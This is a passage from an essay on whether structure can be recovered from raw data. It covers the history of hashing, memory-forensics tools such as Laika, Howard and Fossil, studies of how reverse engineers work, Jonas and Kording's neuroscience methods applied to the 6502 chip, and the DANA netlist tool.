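The third moral is that understanding is a general and open-ended standard that no single test captures. As with the calculator, perfect prediction would not be enough. Green would also have to be able to rebuild the structure, adapt it and explain it. Benson-Tilsen describes the goal as getting "the theory of the program", much as Naur did.

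### Whether designers arrive at the same ideas

The advice to build computers works only if Green and the aliens would invent similar things. The history of hashing gives some support for thinking they would. Knuth traces the idea to an internal memo that Hans Peter Luhn wrote at IBM in January 1953. At about the same time, another group at IBM independently had the same idea while writing an assembler, a program that translates symbolic instructions into machine code. Gene Amdahl, a member of that group, devised the next-free-slot method, which Andrei Ershov independently rediscovered in the Soviet Union in 1957.

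The inventors had similar backgrounds, however. Two of the three inventions came from the same company, and all three came from people programming the digital computers of the 1950s. The inventions also differed in their details. Luhn handled collisions by chaining, in which each slot leads to a list of all the keys that belong there. In memory, a chained table looks quite different from the one in the example. Someone who had reinvented Amdahl's version would already have the central idea, but would need to recognise it in a different form when looking at a chained table.

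Aliens might also have good reasons not to use hashing. Programs can instead store keys in a balanced tree, where each comparison sends the search down one branch and no branch grows much longer than the others. Knuth points out that a tree uses only the memory it needs and puts a firm limit on search time. A hash table is fast on average, but an unlucky set of keys can make it very slow, so he considered hash tables unsuitable for air traffic control. If the aliens cared most about the worst case and Green cared about the average, Green could build an excellent computer without ever thinking of the data structure the aliens used.

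Convergence therefore depends on shared problems and constraints. Green can infer something about these from knowing that the machine is a computer, and could infer much more from knowing what it was used for.

### Starting without a related idea

Red also stipulates that Green knows of nothing close to a hash table. The closest things Red can think of outside computing are alphabetical indexes and sorting objects into groups by drawing lots, and combining the two doesn't give you a hash table.

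*Hans Peter Luhn and the birth of the hashing algorithm* (Stevens, 2018) describes an IBM inventor whose main interest was finding information. In the early 1950s, Luhn worked on a machine that sorted punched cards describing chemical compounds by comparing them with a "question card" supplied by the user. His 1953 memo proposed putting records into numbered "buckets". For the telephone number 314-159-2652, his method splits the digits into pairs, adds the two digits in each pair and keeps the last digit of each total, which gives bucket 45487. To find the number later, a computer repeats the calculation and searches only that bucket.

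Stevens argues that the idea grew out of Luhn's thinking about texts and indexes. Some of the evidence is weak, since Luhn demonstrated his best-known indexing system in 1958, five years after the memo. But Luhn clearly had experience sorting things into bins so a machine could find them. He was working on a practical search problem, as Red recommends, and he started with more than Red allows Green.

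A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street showed how much it can help to have the right idea already. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how a student called Alex solved it. The firm published every weight of a network that returned 0 for almost any text. Its designers had set the weights by hand so that the network computed MD5, a well-known hash function, and compared the result with a stored value. MD5 turns text of any length into a 16-byte number, and its inventor meant it to be very hard to reverse.

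Alex soon worked out that the last two layers compared two 16-byte numbers. He then spent hours tracing circuits without finding any he understood. He rewrote the network as a set of constraints for a computer to solve and cut it from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. A different solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and got no further.

Alex then asked himself how someone would design a puzzle that brute search could not solve, and thought of functions that are hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, so he asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions work in 32 blocks, and learned that most do. He ran several of them on the same texts as the network, compared the results with its second-to-last layer, and found that only MD5 matched.

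This supports the first moral, since days of analysis with complete access to the weights had not suggested MD5, but a question about the designer's purpose had. It is weaker evidence that building leads to new ideas, because Alex found the function on a list of existing ones, and nobody would reinvent MD5 exactly, with all its arbitrary constants, by building useful computers. The raw data also mattered at every stage. The 16 bytes and the 32 repeats helped Alex choose what to try, and the second-to-last layer confirmed that it was MD5. Once he knew the function, he could match the neurons to its variables, and he traced an error on long inputs that Jane Street had not known about.

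Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that language models also depend on existing ideas. In a separate experiment, they stopped four models from writing an algorithm's name but left their knowledge intact, and the models' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

Benson-Tilsen knows his stipulation is severe. He includes it because the dialogue is really about minds, and he believes nobody yet clearly understands their core structure. If he is right, a list of existing ideas would be no use.

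### From computers to minds

Red opens the dialogue by claiming that our own thinking is the only source of real data about how minds work. Blue suggests neuroscience as another source. Red agrees that any difference in a person's mental state involves a difference in their neurons, but says the same is true of programs and memory cells. Red argues that to understand a mind, people should describe it using the distinctions it makes internally for its own benefit.

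For Benson-Tilsen this means studying one's own thinking and changing it on purpose, which he compares to swapping car parts to see what they do. Intervention is important because much about human minds hardly varies, and people tend not to notice what never changes. His example of what might count as data is the old philosophical claim that space must be infinite. Physics does not support the "must", but the claim is evidence of how people think, since even someone imagining a finite, curved universe tends to picture it inside a larger space. Perhaps the mind takes its experience of moving around nearby and extends it without limit.

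The parallel with Green is imperfect because Green learns by building a computer and can find out whether it works. No one knows how to build a mind from principles they understand, so the advice becomes to observe and adjust your own mind, where mistakes are harder to detect. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that earlier attempts to study experience from the inside had little success. The method also assumes that other minds resemble the investigator's. In another discussion, he predicted that researchers studying an artificial mind would come to rely on reflecting on their own thinking, and that this too would fail once the artificial mind developed concepts new to humanity.

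In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, questioned Benson-Tilsen's dismissal of research into how people parse sentences as a poor way to understand minds. Byrnes had found linguistics a good source of ideas. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was thinking about speed, and that such work might be among the best approaches for a 300-year project but not for a 30-year one.

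He added that he distrusts "legible" phenomena, those that connect easily to familiar, standard things. He argued that if the core of something is foreign to us, whatever looks familiar about it is probably some distance from the core. His example was Python bytecode, the simpler instructions that a compiler produces from a Python program. Bytecode preserves some of the program's ideas, but much of its structure comes from the compiler. Similarly, speech might reveal a lot about mouths, ears and the rapid production of words, but little about thought.

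Byrnes agreed that it is much easier to go from a theory to the facts it explains than from the facts to the theory. In 2021 he spent a day reading about schizophrenia and could make nothing of it. A year later, when he had a better theory of the brain, he found that schizophrenia fit into the theory and helped improve it. Similarly, the oddity in Mercury's orbit would not have helped Einstein when he began work on general relativity in 1907, but it probably did a few years later. The observation that gravity feels just like acceleration helped him at the start. On this account, how useful data is depends on what the investigator already understands, and Byrnes saw no reason why familiar data should be worse than other kinds.

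Benson-Tilsen also defended people who collect and organise facts before there is a good theory. Naturalists before Darwin had the wrong explanations, but they gave him concepts such as species and life cycles. Without these, Darwin would have had to start from many separate observations of one bird mating with another. He wanted researchers to raise the share of their effort spent questioning basic assumptions and examining their own thinking from perhaps 2% to 50% or 80%, without entirely ignoring the work of collecting and organising facts.

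Byrnes's point about Darwin also applies to Green. A catalogue of which keys follow which would give Green something definite to explain, even though it is not a theory of hash tables. Byrnes and Green disagree mainly about how much of this groundwork the study of minds still needs, and that disagreement can't be settled by the examples of the hash table and Darwin.

The AI-safety researcher Dmitry Vaintrob made a broader objection in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, though he agreed with about half of the dialogue. He gave physics as an example of an alien computer that people have already deciphered, mostly by ordinary science. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists explained the behaviour of atoms with a patchwork of rules about which orbits electrons could occupy. The rules fitted many measurements, but physicists knew they made no real sense. Werner Heisenberg then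 reorganised the numbers into the first version of modern quantum mechanics. Vaintrob concluded that rough ideas which explain the data slightly better often lead to the right theory, and that physicists have reached the same theories by very different routes.

This is good evidence against any claim that following predictions is fruitless. It does not show that the method is fast, and physics may be an unusually favourable case, as Red's remarks about Faraday suggest. One reader similarly replied that physicists can get almost unlimited data and check their theories easily. Another thought physics is easier because its small parts explain the larger wholes, which is often not true in biology and economics. Vaintrob answered that neural network researchers have even more data and easier checks, but he expected the networks to be messier than physics and harder to describe with elegant mathematics.

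## Recovering a program's structures from its memory and machine code

Security engineers regularly succeed at something close to Green's task. They work out from a copy of a computer's memory which programs were running, which files were open and which other machines the computer was connected to. They can do this because they already know what kinds of structure the memory contains.

Some of this work involves virtual machines, simulated computers that each run their own operating system. The program that runs a virtual machine, called a hypervisor, can read all of the machine's memory, so the hypervisor is a good place to put a security monitor. But the monitor's rules are about files, permissions and processes (running programs), while the hypervisor has direct access only to data such as memory contents and processor registers. Engineers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

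As text, the four bytes 114, 111, 111 and 116 spell "root", the usual name for the administrator of a Linux system. As a whole number on an ordinary PC, they make 1,953,460,082, which could also be a pointer, the address of another place in memory. To tell which is meant, you have to see how the program uses the bytes, for example whether it prints them, adds to them or goes to that address.

*SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of listing the running processes. Linux keeps a record of more than 50 fields for each process and links the records into a list. To read the list, a monitor needs the address where it begins and the positions within each record of the name, the owner and the link to the next record. It also has to distinguish these records from many others. One running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had 29,488 structures of 231 types just for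 scheduling, memory management and input and output.

Engineers can write descriptions of these structures by hand, extract them from the source code or learn them from a trusted copy of the system. Handwritten descriptions soon go out of date, because a new kernel comes out every two or three months and may arrange its structures differently. Using a different compiler can also move the fields.

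A correct description of a data structure can still lead to errors when a tool uses it to read memory. When Linux is about to delete a directory entry, the entry may hold pointers to memory that Linux has already reused for something else. These pointers are harmless to Linux because it never follows them, but a tool that follows every pointer will treat whatever is there now as part of the directory.

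Some tools learn which values matter to a system by changing them. Jain and colleagues describe one that starts with a clean operating system and changes the fields of a structure. When a change crashes the system, the tool adds a rule about what that field can contain. It can then search other memory for anything that obeys all the rules. The test can miss fields that matter, because changing them may not cause a crash. Linux would probably keep running if the tool changed a process's name, but the change would mislead an administrator reading the list of processes.

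A monitor can also list processes without a description of the structures that store them, because the operating system already contains code that reads its own process list. In *Space Traveling across VM*, Fu and Lin run this code on a trusted machine and redirect its reads of kernel data to the memory of the machine under observation, so nobody has to work out how Linux stores the list.

### Sorting bytes into objects

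Laika, which Cozzie and colleagues built in 2008, works without any description of the program. It relies on a habit that almost all programmers learn, organising data into objects. An object is a block of memory that holds related values, such as a customer's name and age. Every customer record has the same layout, so memory contains many objects that follow a few templates, and Laika looks for those templates.

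Laika first reduces each word of memory (four bytes on a 32-bit computer) to one of four types. A word is an address if its value points into the regions where the program keeps its working data, a zero if its value is zero, a string if it looks like text, and data otherwise. This discards nearly all the content, which makes records of the same kind look more alike. Two customers have different names and ages, but both of their records might become "address, address, data".

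The addresses then show where objects are likely to begin. If a word points to location 5,000, Laika tentatively assumes that an object starts there and ends no later than the start of the next one. About 80% of the pointers in the test programs pointed to the beginning of an object.

Finally, Laika searches for the most probable way to divide the memory into objects and the objects into classes. By Bayes' rule, it tries to maximise

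p(classes, objects | memory) ∝ p(memory | classes, objects) × p(objects | classes) × p(classes)

The first factor on the right is high when each word has the type that its class predicts. The prediction allows for exceptions, because the last record in a list often has a zero where the others have the address of the next record. The second factor rules out overlapping objects. The third falls with each additional class, which stops Laika from giving every object a class of its own. As the classes become clearer, Laika also uses the class of object that each address points to. This matters a great deal because only 30% of objects contained a pointer, and Laika had to classify the rest almost entirely by what pointed to them.

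Cozzie and colleagues tested Laika on seven programs whose real data types they knew. On average, two objects that Laika put in the same class had the same type 68% of the time, and two objects of the same type were put in the same class 65% of the time. Laika did best on a card game with 215 objects and worst on a file archiver with 20,993. Much of the error came from leftover data, since objects in use filled only 45% of the memory Laika examined. When Cozzie and colleagues supplied the location and size of every object, the averages rose to 80% and 70%.

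In a binary tree, each record has room for the addresses of two further records, and the records at the ends of the branches have zeros there. The programmer defines a single type of record, but in a large tree Laika is likely to report two. This is an error by the programmer's definition, but the division matches a difference that the program responds to, because a program that searches the tree has to check for those zeros to know when to stop.

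Laika was more successful at recognising programs. Cozzie and colleagues gave it the memory of two programs at once and measured how often objects in the same class came from the same program. The figure should be near 0.5 for two copies of one program and near 1 for unrelated programs. When compared with a copy of Kraken, a malicious program that disguises its code differently in each copy, other copies averaged 0.52 and ordinary Windows programs averaged 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.58, Laika correctly sorted 17 Kraken samples and 14 ordinary programs, none of which had been used to set it. It also made no errors on two other families of malware. Cozzie and colleagues estimated its accuracy at over 99%, but calculated this from curves fitted to a few dozen samples.

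Laika did not need to recover a program's structures correctly to recognise the program. It tended to make the same mistakes on both copies, so the copies still looked similar. Most of the objects it found in Kraken came from the Windows networking libraries rather than from Kraken's own design.

Laika's designers built in the concepts of pointers, text that ends with a zero, and fixed-size objects that occur in many copies, but not those of a customer, a process or a hash table. Laika did worse on several programs that broke the fixed-size rule by attaching lists of varying length to their objects. People also had to interpret its findings using what they already knew about data structures. For example, in a diagram of which classes point to which, they had to recognize that a class pointing to itself indicates a linked list, a chain of records in which each holds the address of the next.

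### Watching a program use its memory

A single image of memory can't show which bytes a program reads together. In *Howard* (2011), Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos ran programs in an emulator (software that imitates a processor) and recorded how the programs used each memory location. They classified a piece of memory as an array (a row of items of the same kind) or a structure (a group of fields with different roles) according to how the program accessed it. This method is close to looking directly for the system's own distinctions.

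Howard tracks how the program calculates each address. If the program reaches location 1,004 by adding 4 to 1,000, Howard records 1,000 as the base. Locations with the same base probably belong together. To find arrays, Howard looks for loops that step through memory, and it reports an array only if a loop accesses at least four items.

However, programs do not always use the same bytes in the same way. Suppose 48 bytes hold four 12-byte records. Before using them, the program may call a standard routine that sets memory to zero four bytes at a time, treating the 48 bytes as twelve identical items. Another loop then goes through the records 12 bytes at a time. Both patterns are real, but Howard chooses the 12-byte one because Slowinska and colleagues gave it a rule that steps of four bytes, the processor's natural unit, are less informative than other steps. The rule is sensible, but it comes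 from knowing how such routines work.

To make a program faster, the compiler may rewrite a loop over 64 numbers so that each pass handles four of them. Howard may then report an array of 16 four-part records instead of the 64 separate numbers the programmer wrote. Slowinska and colleagues count this as a possible misclassification, although it describes the loop that runs. Conversely, if the programmer groups two values into a structure but the compiled program only accesses them separately, Howard reports two unrelated variables.

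Slowinska and colleagues tested Howard on five programs written in C, including a web server and a download tool, and compared its results with the compiler's records. Howard correctly identified nearly all the memory that the programs used. But the tests ran only 50% to 71% of each program's functions, and Howard can't find structures in code that never runs. It also made mistakes on programs that manage their own memory in unusual ways, such as the Apache web server.

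In a demonstration, an analyst used Howard's output to examine the download tool wget. Howard had found a structure that contained the number 3 and a pointer to an array of three items, each containing an internet address. It had recovered this layout by observation, and had labelled the addresses because the program passed them to standard functions whose inputs are documented. The analyst had to infer what the 3 meant, and could reasonably conclude that it was the number of addresses.

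Howard would have shown Green that the slots form one array, but not how the program uses it. Slowinska and colleagues report that Howard can detect the array in which a hash table keeps its data, even though the program accesses it out of order. They left recognising lists, trees and hash tables as such to later work.

### Memory from an unfamiliar operating system

Memory forensics, the study of memory copied from a computer after a suspected crime or attack, usually depends on detailed knowledge of how the operating system arranges its data. The standard tool, Volatility, uses a profile that describes this arrangement exactly for each supported system. Adding support for a new system can take months. Phones, routers and household devices run many systems that no one has described.

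Oliveri, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2023), in *An OS-agnostic Approach to Memory Forensics*, tried to do without profiles. Their tool, Fossil, first finds pointers, using the rules for addresses in processor manuals. On a 64-bit Intel processor, for example, the kernel's addresses must begin with a run of ones, which few ordinary numbers do. Fossil then looks for pointers that form a recognisable shape.

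The most useful shape is the doubly linked list, in which each record points both to the next record and to the one before. Suppose three records are at addresses 1,000, 1,400 and 1,250. The forward pointers move by +400 and then −150. The backward pointers, starting from the last record, move by +150 and then −400. If you reverse the second sequence and change its signs, you get the first. Fossil searches memory for pairs of chains with this property. The test works even if the backward pointers lead to a different place within the records than the forward pointers do, because a constant shift does not change the differences. Random numbers rarely pass the test, at least for longer chains.

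This finds thousands of structures, most of them irrelevant to an investigation. To narrow them down, the analyst can supply something they already know, such as the name of one program that was running. Fossil finds the structures that refer to this name and prints any text at the same position in their other records. If one of these structures is the process list, the output includes the names of all the other processes.

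Oliveri and colleagues tried this on 14 systems, including Windows, Linux, iOS and several obscure ones. Given two process names, Fossil always found the process list, with at most six candidates for the analyst to check. Given one name, it returned up to 300 candidates. Keeping only those that the kernel's code directly referenced cut the 300 to two. With no names, Fossil could still rank structures by how much varied text they contained. The process list ranked between second and sixth on eleven systems, but 41st on Windows 10.

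Fossil was also compared with 51 of Volatility's functions for Linux. It recovered all the structures needed by 69% of them, even though it had no information about Linux. In seven cases it found structures that Volatility missed. Volatility had a description of only one of Linux's ways of managing small blocks of memory, and the test machine was using a different one. A tool with detailed prior knowledge of a system recovers more when that knowledge matches the system, but a small change in the system can make that knowledge useless.

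Oliveri (2023), in *A Zero-Knowledge Approach to Memory Forensics*, uses "zero-knowledge" to mean no knowledge of the operating system. Fossil's designers still used general knowledge of computers. They built in lists, trees and arrays of pointers, the way C programs lay out records, and the rule that a null pointer, which points nowhere, consists of zeros. They chose these structures after checking which ones Volatility's functions use most often, and 79% of the functions use doubly linked lists. Analysts then had to recognise a column of text as program names. To find each process's identification number by looking for a field that increases along the list, they had to know that systems tend to number processes in order and add new ones at the end.

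Hash tables show the limits of this knowledge. Fossil found one in ToaruOS, a hobbyist operating system, because it was a chained table like Luhn's and so contained linked lists. But Oliveri and colleagues note that an array of plain numbers can look exactly like any other block of data. The eight-slot table in Green's computer is such an array, and it has no pointers for Fossil to follow.

The tests also used unusually clean data. Oliveri and colleagues paused virtual machines to copy all of their memory at a single instant, which investigators can rarely do with a real computer. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* that almost all tools copy memory while the system keeps running. Even a complete copy may therefore show a state that the computer was never in, because its first and last parts come from different moments,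 and a pointer in one may lead to data that has moved or vanished in the other. Copying software also occupies memory itself and overwrites some of what it is supposed to record.

### What names give a reader

All these tools recover the shape of data. None can recover what the programmer called it, because a compiler normally needs names only while it is translating the program, and publishers often remove any that remain. An analyst can run the machine code through a disassembler, which lists the processor's instructions in readable form. A decompiler goes further and produces something like source code. Where the programmer wrote

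total = price × quantity

a decompiler might give

v3 = a1 × a2

Both lines do the same calculation, but the second could equally be computing the area of a window. The reader has to trace a1 and a2 back to their sources to find out.

Some of the programmers' terms usually survive, because a program needs the text that it displays to users and often refers to outside functions by name. An error message such as "wrong password" can take a reader straight to the code that checks passwords. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), 16 reverse engineers went back over programs they had analysed. They typically started with an overview, using this text and the outside functions to choose which parts to read. They then scanned those parts for answers to particular questions, and finally ran experiments, often by executing the program.

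In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured in more detail how people read code. They gave two unfamiliar programs to 33 experts and 39 novices and recorded 272 hours of work. Participants read the disassembled code on a website that blurred everything except the block under the mouse pointer. A block is a short run of instructions that the processor executes in order. Experts looked at fewer blocks than novices did and left 22% of them within two seconds. Novices returned more often to code they had already seen.

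This suggests that much of the experts' skill lies in knowing what to ignore. The same is probably true of reading ordinary source code, where earlier researchers had found that experienced programmers look for "beacons", familiar patterns that reveal what a piece of code is for. But the blurring made quick glances difficult, and Mantovani and colleagues did not let participants use a decompiler or run the program. Participants also had some help from the program's text and the names of library functions, which the website displayed. The study did not compare reading with and without this information.

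Participants could rename functions and variables as they worked, which is normal practice in reverse engineering. A good name saves the reader from working out the same thing twice, but a name can also record a guess that later turns out to be wrong. In *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), experienced engineers reported trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results.

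Mantovani and colleagues cite earlier work on decompilers in which better variable names and fewer jumps from place to place made the output more readable. But readers may still misunderstand a program that is easier to read. Group B in Naur's compiler case, for example, had all the original names and still missed the structure.

Language models can now translate machine code into readable source code and suggest names for its parts. They draw on a very large number of human-written programs, so they use far more prior knowledge than Laika or Howard. A model might well call wget's unexplained 3 "address_count". An engineer can check the translated code by compiling it and comparing its behaviour with the original's. This doesn't check the names, because the compiled program would behave the same if the model had called the number "max_retries". To test the name, the engineer has to look at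 what the program does with the number, for instance by changing the 3 to a 2 and seeing whether wget ignores the last address.

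## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Laika, Howard and Fossil work because their designers knew what kinds of structure a program's memory contains. Neuroscientists lack this knowledge of the brain, so they usually can't check a method's results against a correct answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand.

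They took the idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002). Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, wanted to know why his field seemed to understand its subject less as it collected more facts. His mathematics teacher had recommended testing any approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

The biologists obtain many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. One biologist discovers that the music stops without a long metal rod and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, which he names the Really Important Component. They disagree until someone finds a switch that determines which of the two parts a radio needs. The parts are evidently aerials for different wavebands, but nothing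 in the experiments leads the biologists to the idea of a waveband.

Lazebnik thought this approach might repair a radio with one burnt part but would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since neither their appearance nor their connections would show the fault. A repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a standard language for circuits. This language includes quantities such as capacitance and lets engineers recognise familiar units, such as amplifiers, in a device they have never seen.

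### The chip and an engineer's explanation of it

A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's games console. Visual 6502, the group that photographed the Sinclair chip, had also photographed this one and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording compare the resulting wiring list, or netlist, to a connectome, a complete map of the connections between units in a nervous system. A simulator based on the netlist outputs the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

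*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran too slowly and nobody had reconstructed the circuits for the controls.

An engineer would explain the chip as a repeating cycle. Suppose the next instruction in memory is to add a number to the accumulator, a register that holds the latest result. The chip fetches the instruction, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. These signals send the number and the accumulator's contents to the arithmetic unit, which adds them and returns the sum to the accumulator. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit's adder consists of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates of a few transistors each. Most of this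 explanation doesn't refer to individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone towards such an explanation.

### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording first analysed the wiring. In earlier work they had written an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by how they connect and how far apart they are, and they ran it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. One of the resulting groups consisted of transistors that help to store bits. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled when the registers could use a shared set of wires. These roles are real, but Jonas and Kording could label the groups only because they knew the circuit. A biologist might have reported several types of transistor, when the chip physically has only one, and nothing in the grouping showed what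 the registers were for.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated studies of brain damage by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time, jamming each in the "on" state, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Two hundred were essential to two games and 186 to just one. Those 186 are not dedicated to particular games, because the chip's transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders. If only Donkey Kong happened to use a certain instruction while starting up, disabling a transistor needed to decode that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong. The 1,565 are not necessarily useless either, since a fourth game might need them.

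Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by its tuning, which is how its activity varies with a stimulus or movement. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the console drew a pixel, and compared this with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five examples, and knew that none of the five directly helped set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game involve both different pictures and different calculations.

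Most pairs of transistors switched on almost independently of each other. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the recordings to break up any coordination, the number of transistors switching on together changed a great deal, so the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Recordings from nerve cells show the same pattern. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how the cells interact, but the chip produces it with parts that interact in a very simple way.

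Averaging the switching within small regions of the chip gave signals much like those from electrodes in a brain. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow rhythms were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportion that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a brain poised between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms reflect something periodic, but they are a by-product of its calculations, and no part of the chip uses them to do its work.

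Jonas and Kording also tested the same regional signals for Granger causality, a standard way to look for influence between brain areas. Signal A Granger-causes signal B if the past of both signals predicts B better than B's past alone. The test correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, and the decoder influencing the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the chip couldn't have told which results were right. They would also have had to guess where to measure, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded from parts whose functions they already knew.

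Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises many recordings as combinations of a few patterns over time. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Without the list of known signals, an investigator would not have known what any of the six patterns represented. The clock phases and the read/write signal are good candidates for the system's own distinctions, because large parts of the chip respond to them, but they reveal very little about how the chip adds or what an instruction is.

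Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring and raw states, and could disable any part of it. They don't consider wiring maps useless, since they needed one to simulate the chip. But the simulator, like the million-entry table of sums, gave complete predictions without an explanation. Of the remedies they suggest, they think better theory could most obviously have helped. If they had known that processors have adders, they could have searched for one. Benson-Tilsen's Green has the same difficulty with hash tables.

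### Objections to the experiment

Jonas and Kording themselves raised the objection that the games were a poor choice of task. The chip only started them up, which involves many kinds of calculation at once. Suppose the chip ran a program that only added pairs of numbers, and investigators recorded which digits of the binary sum went wrong when they jammed each transistor. A fault in the adder for the third digit could spoil that digit and, through the carry, those to its left, but never those to its right. From many such faults, someone could work out the order of the digits and discover the carry, using information that is lost when investigators check only whether a picture appears.

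So interventions can be far more informative than they were here. But to choose this task, investigators have to know that addition is one of the chip's basic operations, and they have to be able to make the chip do only addition. Neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one of its brain's abilities.

Other critics think brains are too different from processors for the comparison to work. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains rewire themselves as they learn and often have spare circuits that take over when others fail, whereas a processor runs many programs on fixed hardware. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small, has one kind of part and always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

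This reply holds for noise and size, but the methods may work better on a brain because its parts are more specialised. The 6502 uses the same adder for scores, positions and timers, so no method should find a part of it devoted to one game. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised, and removing a specialised part may reveal more. Their results therefore show that a system can produce brain-like data for which the usual interpretation is wrong, but not how often that interpretation is wrong for brains.

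According to Medical Xpress' *Classic video game system used to improve understanding of the brain* (2017), the researchers who studied the microprocessor did not try every existing method. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster names direct stimulation of small groups of cells as one they left out. An investigator could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful to discover logic gates, then move on to adders and larger units. With the wiring list, this might lead to the engineer's explanation. Benster doubts it would work as well for the brain, because nobody knows what the units above the single nerve cell are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

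Kording returned to the chip with more interventions and a newer kind of analysis in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). Wang and Kording disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle, because the wiring list shows connections but not the direction of influence. The influences also changed over time. Disturbing the same transistor affected a great many others at one moment, a few at another and hardly any at a third.

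Wang and Kording then trained a transformer to predict, from undisturbed recordings of two transistors, whether the first influenced the second. They measured how reliably each method ranked true influences above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. On transistors left out of training, the transformer averaged 0.48, compared with 0.13 for both correlation and Granger causality. It did about as well on the two games it had not been trained on. However, training required many known examples of influence from the same chip, which neuroscientists don't have for a brain. The output is also just a list of transistor pairs, which doesn't show which transistors form registers or adders.

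### Recovering registers from a wiring list

Security engineers often have to check a chip for unauthorised circuits when they have only its netlist. By 2013 they had tools that could find adders, multipliers and counters by comparing pieces of a circuit with a library of known components. So Jonas and Kording's later claim that no algorithm gets much further from wiring to function than sorting cells into types was untrue for chips.

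*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that looks for registers and needs no such library. It starts from a netlist, a list of logic gates and flip-flops. Flip-flops are one-bit memory cells that take a new value when the clock ticks. A 32-bit register consists of 32 flip-flops, but the netlist has no names and doesn't show which flip-flops belong together.

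DANA first replaces all the logic between flip-flops with arrows showing where data can flow, so it doesn't use what the logic calculates. It then tries various ways of grouping the flip-flops. For example, it may merge two groups that receive data from the same earlier groups, or split a group if some members send data to different places from the rest. The program runs many sequences of these steps, selects groups by a vote among the results, and repeats the process from those groups until nothing changes.

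Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs. They knew the real registers from the names the designers had given them, and they hid those names from DANA. The table gives results for the versions made as custom chips. A score of 1 means that DANA's groups matched the real registers exactly. For the last column, the analyst also told DANA which register sizes to expect.

| Design | Flip-flops | Score without expected sizes | Score with expected sizes |
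|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit processor | 208 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 32-bit processor | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DES encryption | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| SHA-3 hash function | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| OpenTitan security chip | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The first row is the closest comparison because the 6502 is also an 8-bit processor. That analysis took a fifth of a second. Some of the low scores understate what DANA found. In the DES circuit, it merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit register, but it did this consistently for all sixteen rounds of encryption, so the overall structure was still visible.

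An analyst who knows what to expect can learn a good deal about function from the groups alone. Albartus and colleagues knew from public documents that OpenTitan uses AES encryption with a 256-bit key and works on 128 bits of data at a time. DANA found a 256-bit register that sent data to a 128-bit register but received none from it. They concluded that the first held the key and the second the data, and the design documents confirmed this. To find the program counter, which records the address of the next instruction, they set DANA to look for 31-bit registers. This narrowed the search from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

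DANA's success depends on assumptions about how people design chips. It puts flip-flops in the same register only if they share a clock and control signals and belong to the same stage in the flow of data. Its vote disfavours groups of fewer than eight, because data mostly moves through large registers. Someone would also have to recognise the gates and memory cells in the 6502's list of transistors before using DANA on it. Still, a suitable program can clearly recover a chip's registers quickly from its wiring. Jonas and Kording got no further with the wiring more because of their methods than because of their data.

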